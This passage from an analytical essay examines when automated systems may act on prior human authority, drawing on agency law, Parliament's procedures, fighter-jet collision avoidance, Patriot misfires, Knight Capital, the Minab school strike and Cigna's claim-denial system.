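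Liu's claim is more convincing if narrowed to say that approval in ordinary software is often a procedure the program can skip, as Yue discovered. Even there, designers have begun to make authorisation a condition of acting. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes that every act by a company's AI agents carry a verified authorisation before a checkpoint admits it. Goujon also states the assumptions behind such a guarantee, which Liu leaves implicit in the word "non-bypassable". The checkpoint must work correctly and cover every path, the cryptographic keys must be uncompromised, and the system must execute exactly the act that the checkpoint verified.

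### Consent, veto and ratification

Consent means that someone must approve an action before it happens. A veto lets the action go ahead unless someone rejects it in time, and ratification means that someone approves it afterward.

The British Parliament uses all of these for statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. According to Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, a draft affirmative instrument cannot take effect until Parliament approves it. Most instruments instead follow the route described in UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, and become law unless either House annuls them, usually within 40 days. In emergencies, ministers can use a "made affirmative" instrument, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days. The Institute for Government calls this a form of retrospective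 approval.

The House of Commons hardly ever refuses under either of the first two procedures. It last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, and by UK Parliament's account it last failed to approve an affirmative one in July 1978. The powers may still have an effect, because ministers may avoid proposing rules that the Commons would reject. But counting refusals doesn't show how requiring consent differs from allowing a veto. If Parliament does nothing, a draft affirmative instrument never becomes law, while a negative one does.

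The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, gives more detail on what makes an approval valid, but it can serve only as an analogy for software. Kleinberger (2011) notes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in law, even if it acts as an intermediary. The analogy is also limited because a benefits agency's powers over claimants come from statute, whereas agency law is mostly about private dealings. Lawyers call the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". This section uses "representative" instead of "agent" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

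Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, representatives have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. They must believe this when they act, so permission given last month is not enough if they have since learned that the principal would object.

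Section 2307 of the California Civil Code (2009) allows a principal to confer authority before or after the act, by "a precedent authorization or a subsequent ratification", but ratification has to meet stricter conditions. DeMott, a law professor at Duke and the lead drafter of the *Restatement*, explains in *Ratification* that prior consent can be very general and may cover everything a representative does for the principal. A principal who ratifies, by contrast, must know all the material facts and make clear which conduct the approval covers.

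DeMott gives the example of a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other motorist's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court would not accept this argument without further investigation of the facts, because the papers he signed included no statement that accepting the payment would approve the settlement.

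Under section 2313, California also bars anyone from ratifying an unauthorised act retroactively if doing so would prejudice third persons who haven't consented. If a team leader arrived in the morning, found 800 overnight suspensions and clicked "confirm all", her approval would be defective by the standards of agency law, because she wouldn't know the facts of the cases and the recipients who would lose money wouldn't have consented.

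Another problem with ratification, according to DeMott, is that a principal can wait to see whether an unauthorised deal turns out well before adopting it. A benefits agency could likewise adopt its software's suspensions when they saved money and disown them when they caused a scandal. Kate Crawford, a University of Southern California researcher whom Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame the algorithm in this way. Making the agency answer for every suspension would prevent this, but the tenant would still have missed a rent payment before anyone had judged the case.

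An unused veto is even weaker evidence of approval. DeMott writes that a principal who knows the facts and stays silent has not consented by silence alone, although a court may infer consent from earlier dealings or from the principal's keeping the benefits. When 800 payments stop at 5 p.m. because no caseworker reached them, the caseworkers do not even know the facts. Any authority for those suspensions must come from whoever approved the 5 p.m. rule. That person may have considered carefully which payments the rule should cover, or may only have wanted to clear a backlog.

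### Four levels of prior authority

People can authorise a single action, a plan of several steps, a defined class of actions (a standing authority), or the rules that designers build into a system. At each level the person judges something different.

| Level | Example at the benefits agency | What the person has judged | What the person has not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | A caseworker approves stopping one tenant's payment | Whether this payment should stop, given the file | Facts missing from the file |
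| Plan | A caseworker approves a series of steps for one household: request bank statements, wait 14 days, suspend the payment if none arrive | Whether these steps are a fair way to handle the case | Events during the 14 days, such as a stay in hospital |
| Standing authority | The director allows the software to stop payments to people listed in the register of deaths, up to 50 a day until 31 March | Whether payments of this kind should stop | Whether each match is correct, or has confused two people with the same name |
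| Rules fixed at design | The agency adopts software that suspends a payment if two income records differ by more than £300 a month | Whether the rule is sound in general | Any actual case, and anything that has changed since the design |

The table assumes that people do the judging their role calls for, but they may not. Deciding each case individually is also not always better than deciding for a whole class. A caseworker with 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file may judge an individual suspension badly, while a director who spends a week with lawyers and error statistics may judge a whole class of suspensions well. But the director cannot notice details of individual cases, such as a letter from a hospital in one tenant's file.

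AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents, lets users approve a single purchase or give an agent standing authority. In AP2's original terms, a Cart Mandate records the user's final approval of a specific cart, including the exact items. An Intent Mandate allows the agent to buy things within set limits when the user is not present, so the user has judged those limits but not each purchase.

Plans and standing authorities can become outdated. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a representative's authority ends once new circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the hospital letter arrives on day ten, a sensible assistant would stop and ask the caseworker, but software will suspend the payment on day fourteen unless someone has set it up to recognise such letters. An expiry date limits how long an outdated permission can do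 harm, but it would not have helped this household.

Some legislatures have allowed computers to make benefit decisions without a person approving each one. Services Australia's guide lists a section of Australian social security law on the use of computer programs to make decisions. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The section does not itself require that officer to have judged any particular case or chosen the rules. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel warns that a lack of human oversight may still make such decisions unlawful.

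Rules fixed at design also need the approval of someone with the authority to set them. A contractor who types "£300" into the code sets a threshold without the authority to do so. The threshold gains authority only when someone at the agency who is entitled to set it knows about it and adopts it.

### When a grant is too broad

If people can give permission at the design stage, the principle may seem to forbid nothing. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), asked what decision an AI system could make that a human had not in some sense delegated to it, since people build these systems. He answered that people should consciously choose which decisions to leave to the machine. For example, the operator of a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will. Greene thought this would be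 much harder with flexible systems, and asked how anyone could "delegate anything without delegating everything".

A request can leave details open because it gives authority for what it implies as well as what it states. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of asking a mechanic to repair a car's brakes. The owner need not specify which socket to use or which way to turn it, and obviously has not authorised a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

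Section 2322 of the California Civil Code sets a more useful limit. Authority in general terms, "however broad", does not allow a representative to define the scope of that authority. Suppose the director permits the software to suspend "any payment that looks suspicious". The software then defines the scope of its own permission, because it determines what counts as suspicious. If she instead permits it to suspend payments to people in the register of deaths, she has set the limit herself, and an auditor can check whether a suspension falls within it.

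Courts face a similar question with search warrants, which are a form of prior authority for the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized, as quoted in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant covering every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Under the process the warrant described, Google gave police more information about fewer people at each step, and finally named three of them, including Okello Chatrie.

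In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that this was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that Justice Jackson would have ruled the search unconstitutional. No judicial official had supervised the later steps, and in her view the process left too much discretion to Google and the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in New Orleans had gone further in another case, holding that geofence warrants are always prohibited general warrants. Jackson's objection also applies to a plan for an AI agent. A person may approve every step in outline and still leave the important choice, which in the geofence case was whom to identify, to those who carry out the plan.

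The breadth of a grant depends less on how many actions it covers than on whether the cases differ in ways that would have changed the director's decision. At 2,000 suspensions a day and 250 working days a year, one signature could cover 500,000 suspensions. If all of them concerned people who had died, the director could have judged them all together, because the same reason would apply to each. But a permission for only 20 suspensions may be too broad if the cases include a fraudster, a seasonal worker and a patient in hospital.

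Precise wording does not guarantee this either. A threshold of £300 a month is exact, but the director may never have considered that it would catch seasonal workers whose monthly income varies. To check, someone can show her a sample of cases the rule would cover, including unusual ones, and ask whether she meant to authorise each suspension. If many of them surprise her, the rule covers more than she intended, and she should narrow it or require a caseworker's approval for the doubtful cases.

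No sample will include every situation. When one arises that the principal did not foresee, section 2320 of California law lets a human representative disobey instructions if this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. A similar power for software would let it decide for itself when its limits no longer applied, unless the director had specified in advance which emergencies qualified and what the software could do in them.

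## Actions too fast for a person to approve

Some emergencies leave only a second or two to act. If a machine had to wait for a person's approval in these cases, people it could have saved would die. This is a serious objection to requiring human authority first, and some of the best evidence for it comes from fighter aircraft.

### Pulling up and braking

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A cockpit warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots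 died in separate crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

The aircraft's computer combines its position, speed and attitude with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path that an immediate recovery would take and compares it with the ground ahead. If the margin has almost gone and the pilot has not acted, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command lists design rules that allow the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, because an earlier pull-up would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. The system needs no action from the pilot, as Defence Blog notes, but a conscious pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick.

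Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, who lost consciousness under high g-forces in an F-16. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up while he was unable to act. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, presumably a later count. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and has an interest in the number, but the two counts nearly agree.

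The authority for the pull-up comes from the Air Force, which decided in advance that an F-16 about to hit the ground should pull up. It cannot come from the pilot's ability to override the system, because the pilots who most need the system are unable to do so. The Air Force could judge all such cases together because the same reason for pulling up applies to nearly all of them. A mistaken activation may spoil an attack run or startle a pilot, but it seldom does worse.

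Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in the second and a half that a driver may need to react. In a 2017 study of US crash rates, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often than cars without the technology. Cars that also braked by themselves did so 50 percent less often, so much of the benefit came from not waiting for the driver. But false alarms matter more in cars than in aircraft, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. US regulators have investigated such complaints about Honda and Tesla cars.

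A rough formula shows when it makes sense to let a machine act at once. Let *p* be the share of activations that are false alarms, *D* the harm from waiting when the danger is real, and *W* the harm from acting on a false alarm. If a person would always decide too late to help, acting at once does less harm on average when

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *W*

If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, automatic braking is the better policy even when 99 of every 100 activations are false, though drivers would probably switch such a system off. If a mistaken action is instead 1,000 times as harmful as waiting, acting is better only if fewer than about one activation in 1,000 is false. Someone has to estimate these harms and error rates before the system is used in real conditions, and the estimates may be badly wrong.

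### Patriot and Knight Capital

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's rules allowed it to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the soldiers had about one minute to decide.

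The software's criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had limited contact with other units that might have recognised the aircraft. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and given them little practice with false alarms.

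A person did approve this shot, but the approval depended on the computer's label. Commanders had authorized shooting down missiles, and the software determined which objects were classified as missiles. In effect, it set the scope of its own permission, as benefits software would if an agency director let it suspend "any payment that looks suspicious".

On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). A false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

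The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust it, and that its designers had intended it to be used this way against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, Patriot was likely to misclassify at least one, even if such errors were very rare. In the formula, *p* was far higher than anyone had assumed because real targets were scarce.

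Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, lost money through a software error on 1 August 2012, the day it was due to start handling orders under a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and a later change had disconnected the function's check for whether an order was complete.

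When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had authorised its software to fill customers' orders, but not to trade without limit. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted positions piled up, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight did not treat such messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Some staff had the authority to stop the trading, but they had no written procedure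 for responding to a failure of this kind.

### Rules on the use of force

Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that people must be involved in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but do not have to control it manually.

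The directive also requires such a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack are exempt from review. The objection from speed is strongest for these systems because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and because a small object approaching at very high speed is usually easier to tell apart from a civilian than a person or a building is.

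The 2023 directive appears to have survived at least until the summer of 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update to its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The military's organisation is changing faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it. A new command could use autonomous weapons far more widely without any change to the directive, because "appropriate" has no fixed minimum.

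No international treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on one. The main chance to meet it that year was a Geneva review conference for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin negotiating rules there. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and with no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement"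 but conceded that the glass might be half empty. For now, the limits on what a weapon may be authorized to do depend mostly on national policy and the general law of war.

Nuclear policy shows that the need for speed alone does not justify letting a machine act. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president may have only minutes to decide whether to respond. Even so, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement, and neither provides for inspections. The American promise is wider than the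 statement with China, because the word "informing" covers the warning systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way.

The case for these promises rests on the size of *W*. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right: sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. But an automated system with standing authority to retaliate could have launched missiles without waiting for anyone's judgment, and nobody could have reversed the mistake.

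### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir, helped American forces select targets that day. The public evidence only partly supports the many reports that describe the strike as an AI error.

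The strike and Maven's role in the wider campaign are both well established. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the US had opened a formal investigation. Associated Press (2026) found in July that at least one American missile had hit the school and that the military had evidence of this almost immediately, though the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles and 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, including the 168 children and 14 adults given by Iranian state media, according to KEYT. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify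 top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Most of the explanations for the mistake come from unnamed officials. The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign, in April, but *Newsweek* reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The officials' accounts agree on the main point, that US records still listed the site as an Iranian military facility. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, walls and separate entrances had apparently divided the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI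 to pick thousands of targets* (2026) also describes the missed note, citing the *Los Angeles Times*.

Maven's contribution to this strike is disputed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the site as a target and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests the older version lacked a useful check, but does not show that the check would have caught this error. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the investigators reportedly named several contributing failures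 and the Pentagon has published no finding that blames AI.

*The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that in March Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology, with AI. A supplier can take credit for speed and decline responsibility for the data without contradicting itself. But if the staff expected the software to notice an old record, and the supplier thought this was the staff's job, nobody was checking for old records.

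Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (2026) says a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

No one has reported that Maven launched the missiles. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg described the software as informing a human process. If they are right, the strike met a simple requirement that a person approve each target. The UN mission still found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

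### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That average of one every 86 seconds does not prove that nobody judged the targets, because many teams can work in parallel and officers can examine a target weeks before an attack. Twenty teams working around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each target.

The Pentagon had cut the Central Command team that works to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Working 24 hours without sleep, ten people dividing 1,000 sites among themselves could have spent about 14 minutes on each, while one person could have spent about 86 seconds. Nobody from that team assessed the Minab site. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes with Maven.

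More time might not have been enough, because the approver and the software relied on the same outdated record. An officer who opened the file would have seen the site listed as a military facility. A second check is much more useful if it draws on different information, such as a recent photograph, or if someone is assigned to look for reasons not to strike. Without either, the person approving each target confirms that the proposal matches the database but hardly judges whether the attack should happen. The decision to fire on the Tornado had the same weakness, although the crew that fired had one minute and faced what looked like a missile.

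In Minab, the pace came from an order for an extensive opening assault, not from an approaching missile that forced a decision within seconds. Commanders can have good reasons for such an order, since surprise may protect their own forces and a mobile launcher may be gone an hour later. But those reasons apply to some targets much more than to others. The school had stood in the same place for years, so commanders could have waited for a new photograph of it.

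The available evidence so far gives little support to the argument that AI targeting might make fewer mistakes than tired officers do. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures may be out of date, and they concern recognising objects in images, which was apparently not what failed at Minab. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Better evidence may be hard to collect. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024 and reported that, according to a US military spokesperson, the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

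### Authority over a class of fast actions

Some actions happen too fast for a person to approve each one, so a rule requiring individual approval for every action is unworkable. A person can still give authority in advance for a defined class of actions. An automated system may then act without individual approval if someone entitled to authorize the class has judged it beforehand, limited it in kind, place and time, and named a person who can withdraw the permission.

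- **Kind.** The grant has to describe the action and its trigger by features that people have tested against the cases the machine will meet, including the harmless ones. "Anti-radiation missiles" was too loose for Patriot, because nobody had made sure that the software's version of the term excluded a Tornado on its way home.
- **Place.** A trigger that works in one setting may fail in another. A rule for firing automatically at fast objects may be sound for a ship alone at sea and reckless under a busy air corridor.
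- **Time.** The permission should expire, and so should the facts behind it. A target approved on the strength of an old record needs a fresh check before the strike.
- **Withdrawal.** The named person needs current information, a working means of stopping the system and a clear instruction to use it. Knight's managers had the right to stop the trading but lost $10 million for every minute they spent finding the cause.

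Nobody can withdraw permission during an F-16's automatic pull-up if the pilot is unconscious. Withdrawing permission can prevent the next action, so the original permission must also limit how much harm the system can do before the named person responds. Knight could have automatically blocked new orders once the account reached its $2 million limit. Patriot launchers could have been required to return to standby after any doubtful shot until an officer had reviewed it.

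A machine that stays within such limits will sometimes fail to act when acting would have saved someone. Even with limits, some fast actions are unsuitable for standing authority. A cap on losses works for a trading firm because the firm can survive losing $2 million. No comparable cap exists for a nuclear launch, where the first mistaken action may be the worst one possible, so a person has to make the decision even if only minutes remain.

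## Why a promise not to replace people is a different promise

An employer can honor a promise to keep people employed while breaking a promise to keep them in control, and vice versa. Companies often speak of the two promises as if they were the same, perhaps because a rule that a person must decide something also means that somebody must hold the job of deciding it.

A promise not to replace people is about employment. In its strict form, an employer promises that particular workers will keep their jobs for a stated period after a machine arrives. In a looser form, the employer promises only that the machine will "augment" people by taking over parts of their work and leaving them the rest. When an employer promises to require human authority, it commits that a system will not carry out a defined class of actions unless a person or institution with the right to refuse has permitted them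 and will answer for the result.

The benefits agency could keep all ten caseworkers to write the letters and answer the telephone, while the software stopped payments by itself. The caseworkers would then have no authority over suspensions. Or the agency could cut eight of the ten jobs and give the remaining two caseworkers real authority. The software would forward only the 80 best-supported cases a day, and the caseworkers would spend 12 minutes reviewing each one before any payment stopped.

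### What companies have promised

The consulting firm Capgemini treats the two promises as one in an article on its website. It writes that the value of AI "lies in not replacing humans", and later that responsible AI is about "who remains in control". Capgemini doesn't specify a number of jobs, a time period, or who could refuse what, so nobody could show that a company had broken either promise.

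The slogan "automating tasks, not jobs" seems more exact, but deciding is also a task. An employer could automate the decisions, leave the paperwork to the staff and truthfully report that no jobs were lost. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Automating Tasks, Not Jobs*, a draft glossary entry, rules this out by explaining the slogan as using AI for specific tasks while people keep the human parts of a job, such as decision-making and creativity. It doesn't settle whether anyone can overrule the people who make the decisions.

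Some companies have said that AI augments people and later used it to do work that their staff had done. IBM's published principles say that the purpose of AI is to "augment human intelligence". In May 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human resources staff, but that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. Whether that counts as augmentation depends on whether one considers the human resources staff or the whole company. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in July 2025 that he thought AI augmented people and doubted that it necessarily replaced them. About two months later he said that Salesforce had used AI agents to help cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of them to other work. Benioff's July remark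 was an opinion rather than a commitment, which is a common problem with such statements.

Evidence on whether employers are replacing people with AI is mixed. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said that AI had not affected employment. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024) keeps a running list of employers that did replace people, last updated in July 2026. *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that some companies are rehiring because the savings they expected did not appear. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of these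 layoffs, but offshore or at lower wages. If so, headcount could partly recover while many of the people laid off stayed out of work. These figures describe employers in general and do not compare what each company promised with what it did.

### Four combinations

The table gives one case for each combination of the two promises. The promise of human authority counts as kept only if the people with the right to refuse can also judge what they are permitting.

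| | Authority kept | Authority lost, or exercised without judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs kept | A California car plant with a no-layoff agreement, where assembly workers could stop the line | A US health insurer whose doctors reportedly signed denials in batches |
| Fewer jobs | Toyoda's loom, which stopped when a thread broke and waited for a weaver | Michigan's unemployment agency, which cut a third of its staff and let software decide fraud cases |

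The insurer is Cigna, and its system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the diagnosis on a doctor's bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

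One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would take about 40 hours, compared with over 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, at five minutes each. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

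Cigna disputes much of this account. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer reply, it put the number at about 50 and said it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks this way. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that the process only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials would be 6 percent of five million claims, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the other 6 percent. Whether the software counts as AI matters little here, because a company can hand a decision over to a simple list as completely as to a sophisticated model.

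In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed. Cigna also argues that the doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies based on medical research. This is reasonable, since a company can judge a whole class of cases in advance. If medical experts had already considered which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, a second look at each mismatch might add little.

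But someone with the authority to decide the cases as a class must have chosen to do so. Cigna's health plans gave the decision on medical necessity to a medical director. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd, who is hearing a lawsuit by patients in California, rejected Cigna's reading of that requirement. That reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which he found contrary to the plan's plain language. He let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue, but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

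That ruling settled only whether the case could proceed, and Drozd has not decided whether Cigna broke the law. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class on 29 October. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

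No one has reported that Cigna dismissed doctors because of PxDx. Before PxDx, the company paid many cheap claims without review, because a review cost more than the bill. The software therefore gave the doctors the new task of signing denials. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial manually would mean hiring many more. A promise to keep every doctor employed would have cost Cigna nothing, but if it had promised that a doctor would judge every denial, PxDx might have been too expensive to be worthwhile.

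### Fewer weavers, with the last word

In Toyoda's weaving mills the opposite happened. A power loom that keeps running after a thread breaks produces damaged cloth. Mills had therefore employed many people just to watch for broken threads, according to AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)*. Sakichi Toyoda, whose family's loom business later gave rise to the carmaker Toyota, built looms that stopped by themselves. In the Type G automatic loom of 1924, a small piece of sheet metal hung from each lengthwise thread. When a thread broke, its piece of metal dropped and blocked a moving bar, which triggered a mechanism that turned the loom off. Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* explains that looms of this kind no longer needed constant watching, so one operator could run several. Toyota still uses the name *jidoka* for having a machine stop when something goes wrong.

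One person could operate three or four of Toyoda's first power looms, according to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Toyoda Power Loom*. With the Type G, one weaver oversaw 30 to 50, according to the same museum's *Group Running of Looms*. A mill with 1,000 looms would therefore need at least 250 weavers at the earlier rate and between 20 and 34 at the later one. Wada (2004), in *Kiichiro Toyoda and the Birth of the Japanese Automobile Industry*, writes that the Type G came out of an effort to have each operator tend more machines. These figures don't measure how many weavers lost their jobs, since a growing mill could have bought more looms and kept its staff.

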